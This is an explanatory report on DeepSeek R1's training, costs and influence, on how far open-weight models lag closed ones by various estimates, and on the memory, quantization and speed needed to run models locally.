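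The extra stages mainly made R1 easier to use. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero 24.7. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, and 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

### Results against OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

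| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming-contest problems | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
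| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI found o1 ahead on six of the eleven measures that had results for both R1 and o1. Most of the differences were small, though o1 was clearly better at recalling facts and editing code. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China, so the comparison relies on each company's figures for its own model.

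The 2025 AIME was a more reliable test because its questions did not exist when either company trained its model. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%. The two models also ranked equally on LMArena, a site where visitors vote on models' answers. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model in the ranking that adjusts for answer style.

R1 did not match every model the leading companies had. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a reasoning model released a month earlier, was cheaper and beat R1 on the three tests for which Google gave results. OpenAI had already shown much higher scores for o3, the successor to o1. But neither company let customers download its reasoning models.

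### Distillation and the six small models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Stanford had done this with Alpaca, using short answers from an OpenAI model. DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples from the third stage of R1's training, which averaged about 5,400 tokens because most included the full reasoning. It fine-tuned each of the six small models on these examples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. Together they totaled roughly 4.3 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text V3-Base was trained on.

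| Model | Made from | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.3 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
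| R1 | V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics but was much worse at science questions and programming. DeepSeek's remark that this model outperformed the best closed models therefore holds only for mathematics, and only against models that do not reason step by step.

Distillation worked better here than in the 2023 study by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, where imitation failed mainly on tasks that the examples did not cover well. Three quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code, the fields where the small models improved most. The examples also showed every step leading to the answer. Epoch AI suggested that a company such as OpenAI might want to keep its models' reasoning secret because a modest amount of it is enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

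DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without learning from a stronger one. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, much as it had trained R1-Zero, and trained another copy only on the 800,000 examples.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
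| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model outscored the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test, and DeepSeek concluded that distillation also took far less computing power. The comparison covers only one base model and one version of the reinforcement-learning method, so a better version might narrow the gap. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the small models considerably, but left that work to others.

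A university or small company therefore gains most when another organisation has already trained a strong model and lets outsiders learn from it. Producing the 800,000 examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $10,000. The cost was this low only because V3-Base and the early version of R1 already existed. DeepSeek warned that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation makes a model's abilities cheaper to run and adapt, but small developers still have to wait for another organisation to release the next strong model.

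### What the cost figures include

Two figures shaped the public's idea of what R1 cost. DeepSeek calculated both by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so neither figure is an amount it actually paid.

| Figure | What it covers | Chip-hours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | The final training of V3 | 2.788 million | Earlier research and test runs, staff, purchase of hardware |
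| $294,000 | R1-Zero, the 800,000 examples and R1 | 147,000 | Training V3, trial runs on smaller models, staff, purchase of hardware |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the first figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The second figure became public only with the Nature paper, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. For that sum, DeepSeek ran 512 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. It had first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, but its cost table omits those runs. The two figures add up to $5.87 million for all the final runs.

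DeepSeek's reported number of chip-hours for V3 is plausible, although some commentators suspected the company of hiding the true number. Epoch AI estimated how much computation a model of V3's design would need and found the reported total, if anything, rather high. Other developers report totals of the same order. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter Swiss model. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about eleven times as many chip-hours as V3, but much of DeepSeek's saving came from V3's design, in which each token uses only 37 billion parameters.

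The omitted work can take a lot of computing. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 tested four learning rates for a single fine-tuning stage, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing that one number took almost 37,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek's table lists 41,000 for all of R1's training, excluding R1-Zero and the examples.

Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis compared quoting the $6 million figure to giving the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on chips and that their servers cost about $1.6 billion in total. These outside estimates are not the cost of R1 either, because they cover hardware that the two companies also used for trading, other models and serving customers.

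The small figures are useful to a team that already has the method, the data and skilled staff, and wants to know what one more training run would cost. A company or government that wants to build an equivalent of R1 from scratch should expect to spend much more, because it will also have to pay for failed experiments. Someone who only wants to use R1 can download it and avoid both costs.

### What R1 caused and what only followed

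At launch, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times as much. The gap in running costs was probably smaller. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's large profit margin, while Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value and the stock market as a whole lost about $1 trillion, according to TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market, training costs range in the billions*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that investors worried DeepSeek's models could threaten the dominance of AI leaders including Nvidia. DeepSeek's release set off the fall, but V3's training cost had been public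 since December. By January, DeepSeek also had a model to compare with o1, and far more people were paying attention.

The fall is poor evidence that cheaper models reduce demand for chips. Patel and colleagues argued that week that AI had been getting cheaper for years and that developers spent the savings on more capable models. They also noted that prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips were already rising. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that investment in AI soon recovered.

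Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, American companies could host the model without needing DeepSeek's permission. Microsoft offered R1 on its Azure cloud from 29 January, and Amazon followed a day later. Their customers could use a Chinese model without sending any data to China, which would have been impossible if DeepSeek had sold R1 only through its own service.

R1 also prompted Hugging Face to start Open-R1, announced on 28 January as a public effort to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released. The team planned to reproduce the small distilled models first, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the full sequence of training stages. By May it had published 350,000 examples of reasoning generated by R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on them, that performed about as well as DeepSeek's. The project had shown that outsiders could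 repeat the distillation, which is the less expensive part, but it had not reproduced R1 independently.

Researchers also took up the training method. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using examples from OpenAI's models, but Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper, said that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the method could work without them. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that reasoning models worked. With R1, DeepSeek gave people outside the leading companies a description they could follow and a model they could check their results against.

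R1's effect on OpenAI is harder to establish. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) notes that OpenAI had cut the price of its flagship model by 80% by July 2025. R1 was one source of pressure, but Google was also selling cheap reasoning models, and the cost of running a model of a given quality was falling anyway.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger of the two has about 120 billion total parameters and 5 billion active ones. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a new strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the top priority. R1 probably made gpt-oss more likely or brought it forward, but Meta and Alibaba had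 also been winning developers with open weights for some time. OpenAI has published nothing showing that it would not have released the models without R1.

The evidence is better for the Chinese search company Baidu. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models, but in February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its next main model, Ernie 4.5. Li told investors that the company had learned from DeepSeek how much opening the best models helps adoption.

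### How much people used R1

Cloutier and colleagues argued in August 2026 that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas the Chinese models of mid-2026 could handle many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. DeepSeek's own list of R1's weaknesses partly supports this, because those weaknesses would have limited R1's use as an agent for office work or software maintenance. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it was poor at producing output in the structured formats that other software needs. It was also not much better than V3 at software engineering, because DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning to that area.

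"No one" is still too strong. In earlier work from the same firm, Zhou and colleagues found that use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers grew nearly twentyfold in the five months after R1's release, while visits to DeepSeek's own website fell. The usage figures came from OpenRouter, which handles only a small part of the market, and the growth started from a low base. They also measure tokens, which may have been used for experiments rather than paid work. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there. Downloads are also weak evidence of commercial value, because one person can download a model many times and never use it.

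Sun's group tested R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of tasks such as analysing and plotting scientific data. R1 offered one of the best balances of ability and cost, though it was not the most accurate model.

The sceptical view also leaves out R1's use as training material, which hardly shows up in hosting statistics. A developer who distilled R1 needed to run it only long enough to generate examples, and could then serve customers with a smaller model under another name. A developer who copied only the method would not appear in R1's figures either. R1's influence on other developers is better documented than its direct use by businesses. Nobody knows how much money those developers' models have earned because of R1, since the developers also drew on other research and their own work.

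## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier by the lag between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from October 2025 to December 2026 put the best open-weight models two to six months behind. Tests with secret questions tend to give longer lags, in some cases eight to ten months. These figures are for the strongest open-weight models, most of which are too large for a home computer. Models that fit on one consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

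### Counting back from the release day

A common way to measure lag starts with the day a developer publishes a model's weights. The researcher takes the model's score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, or on an index that combines several benchmarks. The next step is to find the first day on which a closed model available to the public had scored at least as high:

lag = D − T

Here D is the day the weights became public and T is the day the closed model reached that score.

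In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For R1, D is 20 January 2025 and T is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, so the lag was 130 days. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published on 23 July 2024, the lag was 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

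| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Llama's lag was short partly because the best closed models were improving slowly. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, rather than much more capable. R1, by contrast, had to match a new kind of model.

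An open-weight model's lag is smallest on its release day and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind on its release day, 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and its score had not changed, but its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Measured at the unveiling, the lag was 52 days, but nobody could download the model then.

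On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. A buyer who ruled out Chinese models was therefore about six months behind instead of three.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months, and for January to May 2026 it found an average of four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an Artificial Analysis index and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026. Hugging Face's November 2026 report gave a range of two to five months, according to the Chinese news article *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026).

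The evaluator METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Mozilla fitted trends to these task lengths and found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction.

| Estimate | Date or period | Measure | When an open-weight model counts as level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
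| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | No statistically significant difference | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | No statistically significant difference | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, stricter rule | January to May 2026 | ECI | Higher score | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Equal or higher score | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR task lengths | Comparison of fitted trends | 4.4 months |
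| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | November 2026 | AI World composite leaderboard | Similar score | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Equal or higher score | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each researcher treats near-ties. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 and the closed leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. Epoch AI treated the two as level, so by its count open-weight models had no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka required an equal or higher score and found a lag of 71 days.

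For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, since the open-weight model only has to be plausibly as good. Requiring its central estimate to be higher than the closed model's raised the average lag from four months to six.

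Raschka and Epoch AI also measure the lag from different dates. Raschka counts from the first day a closed model was as good as the open-weight one, while Epoch AI counts from the last day the closed leader was not significantly better. If a closed model leads for two months before a clearly better one replaces it, Epoch AI starts counting two months later than Raschka.

Averaging the lag over time instead gives a larger estimate, because it includes the wait between open releases. If an open-weight model is 64 days behind at release and the next one arrives 90 days later, the lag grows from 64 to 154 days between releases and averages 109 days. Release-day figures therefore understate the lag that someone choosing a model on an ordinary day would usually face.

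The choice of tests can change the answer even more. Cloutier and colleagues compared reasoning models on benchmarks from that period, most of which they ran themselves. On their combined score, R1 did not fully match OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek's updated version of R1 did in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months, which is about twice what Raschka found for R1.

These differences make it hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. In June 2026, the AI company Doubleword found that the lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index had been falling since summer 2024. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend in a straight line, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka's lag on the firm's other index was 93 days. The trend also depends on its starting point. yaroslavvb found a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, so a trend that starts there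 falls steeply, much more so than one that starts a month later with R1.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each technical phase, and found that the time roughly halved from one phase to the next. For the latest phase, models that work as agents, it was 4.8 to 6 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but this is only weak evidence that the lag is growing, because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates and the 90% confidence interval for the first ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

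### Public and private tests

Developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark by building practice exercises that closely resemble the test, and the questions may also end up in the training data by accident. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because the testers keep the questions secret.

A 2026 analysis compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. They estimated a current lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, based on about 110 such measurements. Both lags were smallest around R1's release and had grown since.

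Few benchmarks test every important model, so the analysts discarded a threshold if an untested model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them. The private figure may also be too high because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some private tests were also less private for closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, which may have helped its models reach thresholds earlier.

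The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a similar split when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about level with GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's own nine benchmarks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one test to check that it was running the model properly.

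| Test | What it covers | Questions | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | Public | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | Public | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44% | 78% |

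The secrecy of the tests probably does not explain the whole pattern. Both models scored close to full marks in mathematics, which left little room for a difference. The widest gap in CAISI's results, 39 points, was on a security test that CAISI does not list among its held-out benchmarks. V4 Pro's score on that test was estimated from part of it. Open-weight models may do worse on private tests partly because those tests are harder or cover skills their developers have worked on less. Either way, buyers should not rely on a developer's own scores to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

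### Professional work

Kimi K3 did well on at least one private test. AA-Briefcase asks models to work through large collections of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and design mock-ups. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Claude Fable 5 on 1,574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,501. These are Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, a lead of d points gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of

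1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Fable 5's 31-point lead means it would win about 54% of comparisons with K3. K3's weakness was presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol led it by 189 points, enough to win about 75% of comparisons. K3 also took nearly an hour per task.

The lead was larger on GDPval-AA v2, in which experts grade professional knowledge work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of K3, which gives it an expected win rate of about 63%. That was the largest Elo difference on any benchmark the two models shared. Closed models were also better with very long inputs, which matters for work such as searching a law firm's case files. In a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

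The gap varies by type of task. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each completed 69% of tasks, compared with 70% for Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model, according to 凤凰网, which cites Hugging Face's data. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%. Most of the other open-weight models scored below 10%. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

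A good score also doesn't guarantee that people will choose the model. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though K3 beat it on their own combined score. They attributed this partly to the limits of benchmarks and partly to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming with its models, and publishing weights does not give users an equivalent product.

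### Months behind and distance behind

An open-weight model's lag in months depends only on when a closed model first reached the same score, so it does not show how much less the open-weight model can do than the best closed model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The release of Fable 5, which scored 60, increased GLM-5.2's distance from the frontier but left its lag unchanged. Epoch AI measures distance separately from lag and found an average of 8 ECI points for January to May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

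The capability gap between open-weight and closed models depends on both the lag and the speed of progress. If the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every H months, and open-weight models follow L months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/H) times as long. Mozilla's figures, a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time, give a ratio of 1.74. The table shows the ratio for shorter doubling times with the same lag.

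| Doubling time | Ratio of task lengths | Open-weight task length when closed models reach 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.74 | 6.9 hours |
| 3.9 months | 2.19 | 5.5 hours |
| 2.75 months | 3.03 | 4.0 hours |

Even if open-weight and closed models improve at the same steady pace, the gap in hours grows. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, closed models that can handle 12-hour tasks are about 5 hours ahead. One doubling later, they can handle 24-hour tasks and are about 10 hours ahead. Mozilla found a faster doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If they kept that pace and closed models didn't speed up, the ratio between the task lengths would shrink.

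Raschka's data suggest that closed models improved faster in late 2026. On the Progress Index, Fable 5 was at about 323 in June and Fable 5.1 at about 337 in September, judging by the open-weight models that matched them. Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by early December. Closed models therefore gained roughly 14 points in the first twelve weeks and 31 in the next thirteen, so a three-month lag in December was about twice as large in points as one in September.

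### Models the public cannot test

All these estimates compare models that the public could use at the time. Epoch AI warns that they may understate the gap, because leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

Companies may have a model for months before they release it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, they estimate a gap of 114 days between then and the release of Fable 5. Amazon released Ergo 175 days after Fable 5, which would be 289 days, or more than nine months, after Anthropic finished training Mythos. A fair comparison of the two companies would also need the date Amazon finished training Ergo.

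In a joint statement in early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government first, and they have not published their methods or named the algorithms affected. Outsiders cannot run these models, so Raschka's 93-day figure, calculated in response to the cryptography announcements, does not include them. An open-weight model may match the best closed model on sale and still lack abilities the two companies have found in unreleased models. Publishing weights cannot spread those abilities until another developer reproduces them.

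### Where a few months matter

A lag of a few months makes little difference for routine work such as the Magdeburg hospital's letters. The same is true of sorting customer messages or fixing ordinary software faults, where the best open-weight and closed models now score almost the same. People who use models for such work can check whether one meets their needs and, if it does, ignore more capable models until those needs change.

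The lag matters more for long tasks that a model carries out without supervision, because small errors add up. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of jobs, while one that is right 98% of the time will finish only about 36%. Mozilla concludes from its fit that both open and closed models can do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. If so, the choice between them matters mainly for tasks of eight to twelve hours, although that range moves upwards as models improve.

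Using a weaker model is also a bigger disadvantage when a rival has a better one. A security team, for example, may face attackers who have already found flaws that the team's own model misses. Researchers racing to solve a problem gain little from a model that can solve it only after someone else has published. These users have the most reason to pay for a closed model.

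## Running a model on one's own hardware: memory, speed and cost

The models a person can run locally depend on how much memory their machine has, and the speed of the answers depends on how quickly the processor can read that memory. An 8-billion-parameter Llama runs on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the best closed model when Moonshot AI published its weights, but those weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer. Cost depends largely on how busy the machine is. A data centre that serves many people at once can usually produce a token for less than a machine with a single user, so the best reasons to run a model locally are often unrelated to price.

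### How much memory a model needs

A machine needs room for all of the model's parameters, plus some working memory:

memory in gigabytes = (parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

To find how much memory a model's parameters take up, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter, then divide by eight to convert bits into bytes. Most developers release parameters at sixteen bits each, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes up 8 × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 GB. At four bits per parameter, it takes up 4 GB. The table applies this rule to four models and excludes working memory.

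| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Machine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | Laptop, at 4 bits |
| R1 distillation | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | One graphics card with 24 GB or more, at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, at 8 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 5,560 GB | 2,780 GB | 1,390 GB | One server with eight of the largest AI chips at the very least, at 4 bits; Moonshot recommends 64 chips |

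The working memory mostly holds intermediate results for each token of the conversation, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or 131,072 bytes per token in total. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 1 GB, and one at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens needs 17 GB, which is more than the model's weights take up at 16 bits each. A machine therefore needs more memory to run a model than the weights alone take up.

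Kimi K3's files are larger than the rule predicts. The AI chipmaker AMD (2026) added up the published weights and got 1,561 GB instead of 1,390 GB. Moonshot stored most of the parameters at four bits, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists several parts stored at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

AMD fitted K3 on one server with eight of its MI355X chips. The weights and the working memory for a single million-token conversation fill about 71% of each chip's memory. AMD tested the installation on 1,319 school mathematics problems but published no speeds. A server with eight H200 chips, at 141 GB each, has only 1,128 GB, so K3 would need at least two such servers. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips, or eight servers, because K3 runs more efficiently on them. Most companies do not own such a system, so in practice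 they will rent K3 from a host.

### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Quantization saves memory by rounding each parameter to one of a few evenly spaced values. With four bits, a computer can store sixteen different whole numbers, such as those from −8 to 7. The program picks a scale s for a small group of parameters, divides each parameter w by it and stores the nearest whole number q:

q = round(w ÷ s), and the restored parameter is q × s

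Suppose a group contains the parameters 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and −0.48. Dividing by a scale of 0.1 turns the largest into 7, the highest signed integer that fits in four bits. With three bits the highest is 3, so the scale has to be about 0.233.

| Original | Stored with 4 bits | Restored | Stored with 3 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.23 |
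| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | −1 | −0.23 |
| −0.48 | −5 | −0.50 | −2 | −0.47 |

At four bits no parameter is off by more than 0.02, but at three bits −0.12 is rounded to nearly twice its size. An unusually large parameter can also make the others that share its scale much less accurate. If the first parameter were 7.0, the four-bit scale would have to be 1, and the other three would all become zero. To limit this error, llama.cpp's basic formats give each block of 32 parameters its own scale. The scales take up space too, which is why a "four-bit" Llama 3.1 8B occupies about 4.7 GB instead of 4 GB.

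In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B in thirteen ways with llama.cpp and tested every version on mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table shows the original and six of the compressed versions.

| Bits | llama.cpp format | Size | Average of five tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | F16 (original) | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
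| 8 | Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| 6 | Q6_K | 6.6 GB | 69.2 | 78.2 |
| 5 | Q5_0 | 5.6 GB | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| 4 | Q4_K_S | 4.7 GB | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| 3 | Q3_K_L | 4.3 GB | 68.8 | 74.1 |
| 3 | Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

Down to four bits, the losses are too small to matter for most purposes. The five-bit version scored higher than the original, which Kurt says may be noise. Quality drops clearly at three bits, most of all in mathematics, where one early mistake can spoil the rest of the solution. The two three-bit versions differ by more than three points on average, so users cannot judge the quality of a download by its number of bits alone.

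Storing a model's weights in fewer bits reduces its accuracy more on harder questions. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from two families on three sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points at each step, from sixteen bits to eight and from eight to four. On graduate-level questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 54.5% at sixteen bits, 52% at eight and 49% at four. At four bits it still scored slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did at sixteen (48.5%), and its weights take up less memory (7 GB compared with 8 GB). For a given amount of memory, a larger model stored in fewer bits is often at least as good as a smaller one stored in more.

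Developers can also train a model to tolerate the rounding. Moonshot simulated four-bit storage during the later stages of K3's training, so the parameters adjusted to it. OpenAI also released gpt-oss in a four-bit format. A user who downloads either model gets the same weights as the hosted version, with no further loss from compression.

Some enthusiasts store parameters at much lower precision. One version of the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash uses about two bits for most parameters and eight for the most sensitive ones. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), this version takes up 80.8 GB and fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. However, the article's score for the model comes from the uncompressed version, and the article only estimates how much compression reduces quality.

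### Memory bandwidth and the speed of a single answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce the next token for one user, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each. It therefore spends most of its time waiting for data. The speed at which it can read memory, known as bandwidth, sets a ceiling:

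tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A MacBook with Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 GB a second from memory. To run Llama 3.1 8B at four bits, it has to read about 4.7 GB for each token, so it could produce at most 116 tokens a second. For a model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, it has to read about 40 GB per token, which lowers the limit to about 14 tokens a second.

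| Model on an M4 Max | Memory for weights | Read per token | Ceiling | Speed reported by Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, all active | 40 GB | 40 GB | 14 tokens/s | 8 to 12 tokens/s |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5.1 billion active | 63 GB | about 2.7 GB | about 200 tokens/s | 40 to 60 tokens/s |

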